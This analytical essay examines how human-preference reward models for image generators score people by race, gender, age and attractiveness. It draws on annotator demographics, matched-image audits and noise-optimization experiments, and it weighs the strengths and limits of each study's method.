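The test used each person's own ratings, so it also doesn't show that participants found the same faces attractive. If their tastes differed a lot, their preferences would partly cancel out in a reward model trained on the whole group. The model would mostly learn the tastes they shared, and those are the tastes that could make generated faces more alike.

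### How large the effect might be

Mannering and colleagues also used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. One matchup compared the more attractive generated faces with the less attractive real ones, and the other compared the more attractive real faces with the less attractive generated ones. They ran each matchup 10,000 times with the comparisons in random order.

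| Matchup | Mean attractiveness, generated / real | Elo lead, ranking by fidelity | Elo lead, ranking by aesthetic preference | Elo lead, all participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated faces more attractive | 67.9 / 34.1 | generated by 117 | generated by 131 | generated by 124 |
| Real faces more attractive | 53.7 / 63.5 | generated by 3 | real by 24 | real by 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 12 means about 52 percent. The gap in attractiveness is 34 points in the first matchup but only 10 in the second. A straight line through the two overall results puts the generated faces about 19 points ahead when both sides are equally attractive, a win rate of 53 percent. This is only a rough estimate, but it supports the researchers' view that attractiveness mattered much more than whether a face was real.

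The 124-point gap could still overstate the effect. The researchers picked the faces for each side using the attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking them, so if the rankings influenced the ratings, the gap would be wider. The published standard errors of 0.6 points reflect only the random order of the comparisons, not how much the results might differ with another 47 people. Mannering and colleagues describe the matchups as constructed scenarios, which show that a leaderboard could be distorted but don't measure how distorted existing ones are.

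Even a moderate preference could have a large effect after fine-tuning. A lead of 124 Elo points corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.71. If a reward model learned exactly this gap and the base model drew the two kinds of face equally often, then with a penalty weight of 0.25, the tilted distribution would contain about 95 percent attractive faces. Most pairs of faces differ less than these did, so the loss of within-group variety would usually be smaller.

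### What annotators are asked to judge

The preference for attractive faces was stronger among participants who ranked by aesthetic preference than among those who ranked by fidelity (p = 0.028). The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold, so the study should be repeated with more people. In the first matchup, asking about fidelity reduced the attractive faces' lead only from 131 to 117 points. Wording the question better may weaken the preference a little, but it probably won't remove it.

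Participants who spent longer on the survey also tended to favor attractive faces less, though this result wasn't statistically significant. If it holds up, ImageReward's annotators might have reduced their preference for attractive faces by grading images carefully before ranking them, as Mannering and colleagues suggest.

The HPDv2 guidelines instead emphasize image quality and personal appeal. Wu, Hao and colleagues told annotators to rely more on the prompt when the images were similarly appealing. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above a badly distorted alternative. Two competent pictures usually both match a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", so annotators have little besides appearance on which to base their choice.

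Kirstain and colleagues deliberately collected personal preferences. They argue that people who write their own prompts know what they want, whereas paid annotators have to guess. This is a good reason to use such data to please those users, but a less convincing reason to use it to train a reward model that affects how an image generator depicts, say, doctors for everyone else.

### Who the annotators are

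Wu, Hao and colleagues employed 50 contractors to label images and 7 to check their work. Of the 57, 32 were women and 25 were men, and only 7 were 35 or older. The paper doesn't give their nationality or ethnicity. They were probably mostly in China, since the researchers quote hourly pay in yuan and warn annotators about errors in machine-translated prompts. If so, it would be odd to conclude from the White share in HPDv2 that its annotators had Western tastes.

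The team was small, so each annotator had a lot of influence. The training set contains 107,515 rankings, each by a single annotator, an average of more than 2,000 per person. Hiring may have narrowed the range of tastes further. Candidates ranked 300 sets of images, and the checkers compared the candidates' top choices with their own. Candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their decisions well, and 61 percent of all candidates were hired.

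Pick-a-Pic drew on many more people, but less is known about them. Kirstain and colleagues advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and 4,375 users contributed to the training set. They don't break these users down by age, gender or country. They tried to block explicit content but acknowledge that some remains, and that users' biases may have entered the data. An earlier audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Some of the preference for women in Pick-a-Pic could therefore reflect users' demand for sexual images, though the count by activity can't test this.

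The annotators for *HPSv3* (2025) were also fairly young. The paper reports that 89 percent were between 18 and 40, and 56 percent were women. It presents this mix as an advantage because it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". That is a reason to expect the data on pictures of people to favor youth and current fashions, and to contain little information about what older people like.

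### Whether other raters would choose differently

Individual annotators disagree about which images they prefer. On the HPDv2 test set, where ten people ranked each group of images, two annotators agreed on 78 percent of pairs. Agreement reached 93 percent when one generator was much better than the other, but was only 65 percent between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are closer in quality. Preference fine-tuning often compares images from the same generator, so many of its comparisons are probably close too. Small preferences about the person in the picture are more likely to decide a close comparison than one in which an image is plainly broken.

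It is much less clear whether disagreement is related to nationality, gender or age. HPDv2 doesn't record which annotator made each choice, so nobody can use it to compare the choices of the men and women on the team. Pick-a-Pic identifies users by anonymous codes, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these to model the tastes of the 631 most active users separately. Such models could show whether some users consistently prefer images of certain kinds of people, but without demographic data they can't show which groups those users belong to.

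*Back to the Communities* (2025) asked groups from several countries to evaluate cultural depictions. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age, and the researchers suggest that mixed groups disagree more. Mexican, Swiss and Irish participants complained that images looked Americanized, while South Koreans found many closer to television drama than to real life. Irish participants gave pictures of families fairly positive scores but criticized how many of them included alcohol, an objection that a reward model trained only on the scores would not reflect.

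Comparing countries is difficult because the groups of raters often differ in other ways. *CulturalFrames* (2025) recruited raters in ten countries. Men made up 78 percent of the raters in Chile but 32 percent in China, and the average age ranged from 31 in Chile to 44 in Japan. A difference between Chilean and Chinese ratings could therefore be due to gender rather than culture.

A direct test would show raters from several countries the same pairs of images that differ only in the person's apparent gender, ethnicity or age, and record which image each rater chose. The cultural studies instead measure how well images depict particular cultures. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear how much a more diverse group of annotators would change which people appear in the preferred images.

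## How reward models score images of different people

Researchers can test a reward model by taking pictures that differ mainly in who appears, pairing them with the same prompt, and comparing the scores. Nobody has yet run this test on raters from several countries. Because the test doesn't involve tuning the generator, it can show in which direction the reward would push the generator, but not whether tuned pictures become more uniform.

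A smaller penalty weight $b$ would make the same score gap shift the group shares more. Every reward model has its own scale, so audits often report the gap in standard deviations. Predicting the shift then requires expressing $b$ in the same unit.

For *MJ-Bench*, an early audit, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) edited pictures of people in 80 occupations to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion, then had each scorer rate how likely the person was to do the job. A pair of images counted as fair if their scores differed by less than a threshold. CLIP scored 57.4 percent of pairs fairly, and large vision-language models generally treated groups more evenly than small scorers did. However, a scorer that gave every image the same score would pass on every pair, so a high pass rate may only reflect insensitivity. The test also ignores which image in a pair scored higher, so it can't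 show which people a tuned generator would draw more often.

### Race and gender in matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured direction. They used three collections of AI-generated images, grouped into matched sets in which the person's apparent race or gender changes and the rest stays roughly the same. CausalFace contains faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. The prompts named an occupation or a trait, as in "a photo of a trustworthy person".

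For each reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted a regression to the scores:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \varepsilon$$

They first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is then the gap between women's and men's scores, in standard deviations, and $\beta_3$ allows that gap to differ by race. They also ranked the pictures within each matched set and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

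HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest in every collection. The order stayed the same when the prompt was unflattering, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". If the models had only linked White faces with good qualities, unflattering prompts should have reversed the order. Instead, they seem to favor White faces in general, which would raise the share of White faces in generated images for almost any neutral prompt.

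VQAScore, which scores a picture by the probability a question-answering model assigns to the picture matching the text, showed a different pattern. It ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. This stereotyped association would affect a generator mainly on prompts with a positive or negative slant. Some of the widest racial gaps across reward models came from loaded words such as "thug", "terrorist" and "exotic", which few users would put in a neutral prompt.

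Ranks don't show the size of a preference. A group that always scores 0.01 above the others gets the same rank as one that always scores a full point above, and the two gaps would have very different effects on a tuned generator. The regressions give sizes, but there are hundreds of them, and a threshold of p < 0.05 will produce some false positives. A pattern across many prompts is therefore better evidence than any single coefficient.

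The matching is also imperfect, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. Pictures in a set can differ in earrings, facial hair or background. If the generator used to make a collection rendered Asian faces slightly less convincingly than White ones, even a reward model that scored only image quality would rank the Asian faces lower.

### Scores that follow employment statistics

The gender gaps were widest for occupations. On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation, though this may partly reflect how many of the prompts tested were occupations. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gap for each occupation with the share of women who hold that job, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women do, and men's faces for jobs that mostly men do. The exceptions were mainly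 jobs that mostly women do, a substantial number of which still had higher scores for men's faces.

The direction of the gap changes with the job, so this finding concerns stereotypes as well as variety. Suppose a base model draws 80 percent of its nurses as women and 80 percent of its mechanics as men, and tuning multiplies the odds of drawing the favored gender by 2.7. If the reward favors men in every job, mechanics go from 80 to 92 percent male, which strengthens the stereotype, while nurses go from 80 to 60 percent female, which weakens it. If the reward favors whichever gender usually does the job, both majorities rise to 92 percent, making both occupations more uniform and more stereotyped. An audit that averaged the gender gap over all occupations might miss this change, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

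A lack of context in the images, rather than prejudice, can explain part of the pattern. A reward model partly measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and a face without a uniform or workplace offers little evidence about the person's job beyond apparent gender and age. Scoring a woman's face higher for "nurse" is then reasonable. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where clothes and settings give other clues. Image generators usually include the uniform when prompted for a nurse, so the gaps for faces alone probably overstate the effect of tuning.

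But tuning on a reward that accurately reflects a statistic can still exaggerate that statistic in the images. Suppose 80 percent of real nurses are women, the base model also draws 80 percent women, and the reward model scores women higher by the logarithm of the real odds, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $b = 1$, tuning multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by another 4, giving 16 to 1, so 94 percent of the nurses drawn are women. The base model already matched the workforce, and tuning applied the same odds a second time. Tuning would bring the images closer to the employment figures only if the base model had drawn too few women.

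### A second set of pictures, with different winners

*From Preferences to Prejudice* describes a similar test with full scenes instead of faces. The researchers used the generator FLUX to draw men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. Most annotators confirmed the intended gender and ethnicity in 97 of 100 sampled pictures. The researchers measured the gender gap by scoring each picture against a prompt that left out gender, then subtracting the women's average standardized score from the men's. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test with prompts that also left out ethnicity.

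| Reward model | Gender gap (positive favors men) | Lowest and highest gap by ethnic group | Ethnic diversity index | Implied share of White people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | −0.07 | −0.13 (East Asian), +0.03 (White) | 0.850 | 16.1% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.48 (East Asian), +0.73 (Black) | 0.849 | 10.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.30 (East Asian), +0.03 (Black) | 0.847 | 12.4% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.35 (Latino), +0.15 (Indian) | 0.848 | 15.0% |

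If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.60 means that a random picture of a man outscores a random picture of a woman about two thirds of the time. With a gap of −0.10 or −0.12, the picture of the woman scores higher slightly more than half the time. The directions of the gaps for HPSv2.0 and PickScore are consistent with the weak signs of gender preferences in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2.1's developers haven't released its training data.

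CLIP scored the same pictures and showed almost no gap between men and women, so even if FLUX draws men better, that can't explain all of HPSv2.0's higher scores for men. HPSv2.0 started from CLIP, so the preference must have arisen in training on human choices. HPSv2.0 could still be favoring something that goes along with men in FLUX's pictures, such as darker clothes or harsher light.

The averages for HPSv2.1 and PickScore also hide differences between ethnic groups. PickScore scores women 0.35 standard deviations higher than men in pictures of Latino people, but scores men 0.15 higher than women in pictures of Indian people. A generator tuned on PickScore might therefore draw more Latinas and more Indian men, even if the overall split between men and women hardly changed.

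The diversity index in the table barely moves from one reward model to the next, which seems to suggest that human preference data leaves ethnic balance alone. The method makes this outcome likely, however. *From Preferences to Prejudice* turns each ethnic group's average score $z_g$ into a share with a softmax:

$$P_g = \frac{\exp(z_g)}{\sum_h \exp(z_h)}$$

The index is Simpson's, calculated from these shares. Suppose one of the seven groups scores 0.3 standard deviations above all the others. Its share rises from 14.3 to 18.4 percent, but the index falls only from its maximum of 0.857 to 0.855. Tuning would divide the scores by $b$ before the shares are calculated. If $b$ were a quarter of a standard deviation, the same difference in scores would raise the group's share from 14.3 to 36 percent, and the index would fall to 0.80. So the nearly constant index is weak evidence that a tuned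 generator would remain as ethnically mixed as its base model.

In the last column, both HPS versions put White people below the even share of 14.3 percent, and HPSv2.0 ranks them last of the seven groups. This contradicts Abdel Magid and colleagues, who found that HPS ranks White people first. The two teams used different pictures, prompts and lists of ethnic groups, any of which could explain the disagreement. Until someone scores both collections of pictures with the same version of HPS, it is unsafe to treat either ranking as a fixed property of the reward model.

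### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues directly tested how facial appearance affects scores. They used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time in 100 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ. Editing each portrait for 40 attributes, at four random strengths per attribute, produced 16,000 pictures. They scored every picture with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of the edit.

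For four of the five preference models, the score correlated most strongly with the attribute "attractive". The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another model trained on human choices. ImageReward's score correlated most strongly with "narrow eyes", at −0.39, compared with 0.30 for "attractive". The "narrow eyes" label doesn't record ethnicity, but it would be worth checking whether this correlation is connected with ImageReward's low ranking of Asian faces.

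Results for other attributes suggest that the reward models favor a narrow type of face. PickScore rose with "young" (0.56) and "wearing lipstick" (0.51), and both PickScore and HPSv2.1 rose with "oval face". Scores from HPSv2.1 (−0.58), MPS (−0.46) and HPSv3 (−0.45) fell with "chubby". Such rewards could make people within a group look more alike by favoring those who are young and thin and have similar faces.

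CLIP's scores had no strong link with attractiveness. Since several of the preference models started out as CLIP, this supports the view that the bias came from human choices. Mannering and colleagues also used LAION-Aesthetics as a control because it isn't a preference model, but it is a poor control because it learned from people's ratings of how much they liked images.

The editing model was trained on the same labeled photographs, in which attractive people may also tend to be young, made-up and well lit. Asking it for a more attractive face can change all of these at once, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. "Attractive" may therefore have come first partly because it combines several features that reward models score highly.

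When a language model wrote a caption for each picture, the link between score and attractiveness weakened for most of the preference models and vanished for ImageReward, probably because a detailed caption gives the scorer more to check besides attractiveness. If so, the link should be strongest for short, neutral prompts, which specify the least about who appears in the image.

Mannering and colleagues then tested unedited photographs, using only HPSv3 because the other preference models had been trained mostly on AI-generated images. In two collections with attractiveness labels, the score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, which would account for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. Photographs contain no editing artifacts, but they do vary in quality, and flattering portraits are often better photographs, so the correlation may partly reflect photo quality.

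They also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 attributes while a growing penalty removes the less useful ones. "Attractive" stayed in the model up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next two, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. With standardized attributes, the last attribute remaining is always the one with the strongest individual correlation with the score, so the order adds little here. The wide gap is more informative, because it means that once the regression accounts for attractiveness, no other single attribute explains much of the remaining variation in the score.

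Reward models score ordinary generated pictures during fine-tuning, so results from those pictures are the most relevant here. Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 portraits with each of five generators and measured how predicted attractiveness correlated with scores from the four most affected reward models. Before they tried to remove the bias, the correlation was positive in all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35. Fine-tuning with these reward models would therefore consistently push a generator toward faces predicted to be more attractive. The correlations are weaker than for the edited faces, probably because generated pictures also differ in many other ways that affect the score.

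### Whether results from generated faces carry over to photographs

Most of the evidence on race and gender comes from AI-generated pictures. Xu (2026) argues in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that such pictures can mislead. Xu compared versions of the same picture rather than pictures of different people, making only the skin lighter or darker in small steps and scoring all seven versions, including the original. The test used 54 faces generated by SDXL and 210 real photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced across seven ethnic groups.

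Xu calculated an asymmetry for each scorer, which is negative if darkening the skin raises the score more than lightening it does. In a second test, Xu picked the highest-scoring of four candidates and measured how much its skin tone differed from that of a random pick, in degrees on a scale dermatologists use. A negative difference means the highest-scoring candidate had darker skin than the random pick. The table marks results that aren't statistically significant with "n.s."

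| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, photographs | Shift from picking the best of 4, generated faces | Shift from picking the best of 4, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | −0.051 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |

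On generated faces alone, LAION-Aesthetics appears to score darker skin much higher. On photographs, the effect is less than a sixth as large and favors lighter skin. HPSv2's effect also reverses, while PickScore's effect on selection shrinks but keeps its direction. Xu made 12 comparisons between generated faces and photographs, including those for a third measure, how much any change lowers the score. The effects were significant in opposite directions in four comparisons, disappeared in two, kept their direction in two, and were never significant in four.

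HPSv2 also shows why a tiny score gap can matter. Its asymmetries are under 0.003 points, yet picking the highest-scoring of four generated faces shifted skin tone by 14 degrees, because selection depends only on which score is highest, not on the margin.

In the photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave their highest scores to the original and lower ones to lighter or darker versions. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity. To check that the lower scores weren't specific to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. Scores dropped about as much, by 0.81 times the first drop for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Fidelity doesn't explain every result, since PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores and HPSv2 showed no penalty for any of the changes.

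These results are a good reason to distrust general claims about reward models based on one generator's images. They don't refute the findings about race, as Xu acknowledges. Lightening someone's skin doesn't change their hair, facial features or anything else about them. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered using skin tone as a stand-in for race but rejected it, partly because lighting affects it so much.

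Another, more basic reason is that Xu's test can't detect the kind of preference that Abdel Magid and colleagues report, whether or not it exists. The test compares each picture only with altered versions of itself. If a reward model added half a point to every picture of a White person, the original and all its altered versions would get the same bonus, and the bonus would cancel out.

Xu attributes the synthetic result to differences in how SDXL renders people with light and dark skin. That doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, because each comparison uses a single picture, in which those differences stay fixed. Perhaps SDXL's faces start out too bright, and darkening them makes them look more natural. The 54 generated faces were also a narrow sample, made by combining three scenes, three random seeds and six skin types, so an oddity in one scene could affect a third of them.

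Xu concludes that only tests on real photographs can reveal a scorer's true bias. But Mannering and colleagues are cautious about photographs, because PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 were trained on AI-generated images and may behave erratically on anything else. Xu's results on photographs are therefore most convincing for LAION-Aesthetics, which was trained mainly on photographs.

The most useful images for testing the effects of preference fine-tuning are those the base model generates. If LAION-Aesthetics gives SDXL's faces higher scores when their skin is darker, tuning SDXL on those scores could darken the skin it generates. This could happen even if the scores differ because of how SDXL lights faces and LAION-Aesthetics favors no skin tone in photographs. The same result would be weak evidence about FLUX. The matched sets show that reward models can score groups differently, but they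 don't establish which groups a particular generator would depict more often after tuning.

Scoring real portraits would help answer the separate question of whether a reward model favors White people in general. The Chicago Face Database contains portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues used it to classify generated faces but not to compare reward scores. Running HPSv3 on such portraits would avoid both a generator's quirks and the problem of unfamiliar images, though it would test only one reward model.

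Xu's method doesn't work for body shape, because widening or narrowing a torso distorts the picture, and the scores followed the distortion instead of the person's width. In a pilot with photographs of 62 athletes, LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2 at first seemed to score certain builds higher, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after Xu controlled for height, sex and sport. The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate preference, so it doesn't contradict the lower scores that Mannering and colleagues found for "chubby" faces.

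### What LAION-Aesthetics rewards

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, avoided generated test pictures altogether. They examined how LAION-Aesthetics had scored about 1.2 billion images from the web, all rated at least 4.5 out of 10, and asked which words were common in the captions of the roughly 625,000 images rated 6.5 or higher. Researchers often use 6.5 as the cutoff for high quality. For each word they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

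$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word and score} \geq 6.5)}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{score} \geq 6.5)}$$

A positive value means the word appears among the top images more often than expected by chance. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims. Of the top captions, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 used the word "gay", 9 used "transgender" and none used "non-binary".

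Captions are an imprecise guide to who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues note that people seldom mention that someone is White, so captions can't show how images of White people score. The search term "white" also matches phrases such as "a white dress". The word "woman" may be common in captions of fashion and portrait photographs, which could score well because of their lighting. The edited faces offer some evidence that the person depicted also affects the score. LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to faces with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows, and lower scores to faces with mustaches. Mannering and colleagues saw no pattern in this list, but most of these features are more typical of women.

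Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached the 6.5 cutoff, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No work from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached it. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", a judgment of the world's art by Western taste.

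In Taylor and colleagues' own figures, the type of object seems to matter at least as much as the culture. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and only 1 of its 37,709 items reached 6.5. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, at 4.29. LAION-Aesthetics seems to give low scores to photographs of objects in general, and some departments consist mostly of objects. Taylor and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the scores. A fairer comparison would use paintings from each culture.

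Realistic paintings tended to score higher than other paintings. In WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western works, portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39 percent of the images but 73 percent of those rated 6.5 or higher. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter known for street scenes, 208 reached that cutoff, compared with 1 of 762 by Pablo Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty, which agrees with Xu's finding that altered photographs score lower. Their description is a little too narrow, since Impressionist paintings and woodblock prints also scored well.

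The predictor's higher scores for realistic images are unsurprising given its training data. About 60 percent of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, with votes cast between 2002 and 2012. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87 percent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the predictor alone and weighted the three sources according to what looked best to him.

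A generator tuned on LAION-Aesthetics would probably draw people in fewer visual styles, regardless of how the group shares changed. Some of that narrowing can happen before preference fine-tuning. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by the predictor, so the base model was already skewed toward images the predictor scores highly. Comparing that model before and after tuning would not reveal this earlier effect.

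## What happens when a single image is optimized for a reward

Comparing a reward model's scores for two fixed pictures shows which one gets the higher score, but not whether the difference is large enough for optimization to turn the person depicted into someone else. Noise optimization tests this more directly by adjusting only a picture's starting noise to raise its reward.

### How noise optimization works

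The two studies of people discussed here both use a method called Reward-based Noise Optimization, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, designed for one-step generators. These models turn noise into a finished picture in a single step, so software can trace the reward back through that step and work out how to change each number in the noise. The software gives the noise $\epsilon$ a total score $F$, and in each round it moves the noise in a direction that raises $F$:

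$$F(\epsilon) = \lambda R\big(G(\epsilon, p),\, p\big) + K(\epsilon), \qquad K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\epsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon\|^2$$

Here $G(\epsilon, p)$ is the picture for prompt $p$, $R$ is its reward, $\lambda$ is the reward's weight and $d$ is how many numbers the noise contains. The term $K$ keeps the noise at a typical length, because the generator may produce nonsense from noise of other lengths. The software also caps the size of each gradient. After 50 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring picture it has produced. Eyring and colleagues add up four rewards (HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP), because bad pictures can more easily score high on a single reward.

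They say the final picture still shares significant details with the original, but nothing in the method protects the person's identity. $K$ depends only on the length of the noise, which is almost the same for unrelated noises. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, these generators use noise made up of 16,384 numbers, and two random noises are typically about 181 units apart. The cap on gradients lets the noise move up to about 205 units in 50 rounds, enough to reach an unrelated noise if every gradient pointed the same way. In practice the gradients change direction, so the noise usually ends up closer to where it started.

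Noise optimization isolates the effect of a reward model fairly well, because the generator learns nothing from other prompts and no KL penalty limits the change. But it only searches among images the generator can already make, and it optimizes each one separately. Fine-tuning changes weights that all prompts share, so it can change which image a given noise sample produces. Results from noise optimization are therefore better evidence of the direction in which a reward shifts images than of how far fine-tuning would shift them.

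### How often people became White

Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to start from people of several races, but generators rarely draw a diverse mix from neutral prompts. So they searched for noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from a prompt that asked only for a doctor. They first had the generator FLUX.1 dev draw three reference pictures for every combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. They then adjusted the noise for 400 rounds to make the picture resemble the references, as measured by CLIP. The prompt named the person's gender for the first 200 rounds and was meant to be neutral for the rest.

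They did this with three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α. They optimized one reward at a time from each noise sample for 100 rounds, twice as many as Eyring and colleagues used. A classifier labeled the person's race and gender before and after optimization.

The search often failed. An even split of the 1,800 starting images would have been 450 per racial group, but the classifier labeled 1,114 of the people White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

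Optimizing for HPS turned 89.2 percent of images of non-White people into images of White people, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. These averages weight the three non-White groups equally, and the table shows each group separately. The last two columns use the published rates and starting counts to calculate the share of White people among all 1,800 images. That share started at 62 percent, and Simpson's diversity index started at 0.54. "Incompression" is a control reward that depends only on how much fine detail a picture contains.

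| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | White share afterwards (Simpson's index) | White share with the reward reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 95% (0.10) | 52% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 90% (0.18) | 63% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 67% (0.50) | 60% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 54% (0.58) | 63% |
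| LAION-Aesthetics | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 44% (0.66) | 66% |
| Incompression | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 61% (0.56) | 62% |

Optimizing for HPS or ImageReward nearly eliminated the racial mix, which fits the high scores they gave White people in the matched pictures. Optimizing for CLIP reduced the mix slightly. PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics made it more even, because optimizing for them changed many White people to other groups. With LAION-Aesthetics, 17.6 percent of White people became Asian and 13.8 percent became Black. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that optimizing for rewards collapses demographic diversity, but their figures strongly support this for only two of the five rewards.

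A general measure of variety could miss such a collapse. Eyring and colleagues generated pictures from 50 random seeds for each of 110 prompts and compared them using DINO features. Noise optimization made the pictures less alike, with average similarity falling from 0.77 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo and from 0.84 to 0.76 for SDXL-Turbo, even though HPSv2.1 and ImageReward were among the rewards. This doesn't contradict the results on race, because the prompts covered many subjects, and composition and layout can become more varied while the people become more uniform.

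### Whether the starting noise was fragile

The search for noise could itself explain why so many people became White. It may have ended at rare points where a small change in any direction brings back the generator's usual person, who is often White. If so, optimizing anything would make people White, and the reward model would contribute little to the change.

The Incompression control is a good test of this idea because its reward wasn't trained on any data, and there is no obvious reason it would favor a race. It turned relatively few Asian and Black people White, and the overall White share hardly changed. HPS turned people White more often than the control did, by about 78 percentage points for Asian people, 76 for Black people and 55 for Latino people. The Latino figures are the least certain, since they come from only 78 images and even the control turned a third of them White.

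Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the control in the main text as rewarding fine detail, but their formula in the supplement penalizes it. This inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion, because they ran the control in both directions and neither changed the overall White share by more than a percentage point.

A more serious weakness is that they don't report how much each reward changed the noise. The software shrinks large gradients but doesn't enlarge small ones, so a reward with weak gradients would leave the noise almost unchanged. The people in the image would then stay the same even if a slightly larger change to the noise would have altered them.

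Reversing a reward helps test whether fragile noise alone explains the changes, because the reversed gradient is just as large at the start but points the opposite way. Reversed HPS turned about 25 percent of non-White people White, but it also turned 16.2 percent of White people Black, and the White share fell from 62 to 52 percent. If fragile noise alone explained the changes, the White share should have risen in both directions. However, the 25 percent doesn't measure how much fragility contributes. If HPS favors White people, reversing it pushes images away from them, which would hide some of the drift back to the generator's default.

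The PickScore results are further evidence against the objection, because they would be surprising if every disturbance led back to a White default. Optimizing for PickScore changed many pictures considerably, and 21.6 percent of the White people no longer counted as White afterwards, but only 8 percent of the Black people became White.

So fragile noise probably doesn't explain the direction of the changes under HPS and ImageReward, but it may exaggerate their size. Many images of non-White people started from noise that the generator would rarely encounter by chance, where even a weak pull might change the person shown. A better experiment would draw thousands of ordinary noise samples and optimize those that produce images of Black, Asian or Latino people. A check that needs less compute would move the searched-for noise in random directions, as far as HPS moved it, and count how many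 people change.

The rewards also didn't have equal weight. Eyring and colleagues calculate that, once the scores are on a common scale, their default weights give ImageReward four times the weight of HPS and eight times that of PickScore. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept these three weights. PickScore might have changed more people's race with a larger weight, so the table doesn't reliably rank the reward models by bias.

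### CLIP as both reward and judge

Abdel Magid and colleagues labeled race and gender using portraits from the Chicago Face Database. They averaged the portraits' CLIP features within each of eight groups, such as Black women, and gave each generated image the label of the closest average. But CLIP had also guided the search for noise, and most of the rewards tested are based on it. Optimizing a CLIP-based reward might change an image's CLIP features in ways a person wouldn't see, and the classifier could then wrongly register a change of race.

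The classifier runs on CLIP ViT-L/14, while the search used the larger ViT-H/14, the version on which HPSv2 and PickScore are built. Using different versions reduces the overlap, but two networks trained for the same task can still make similar mistakes.

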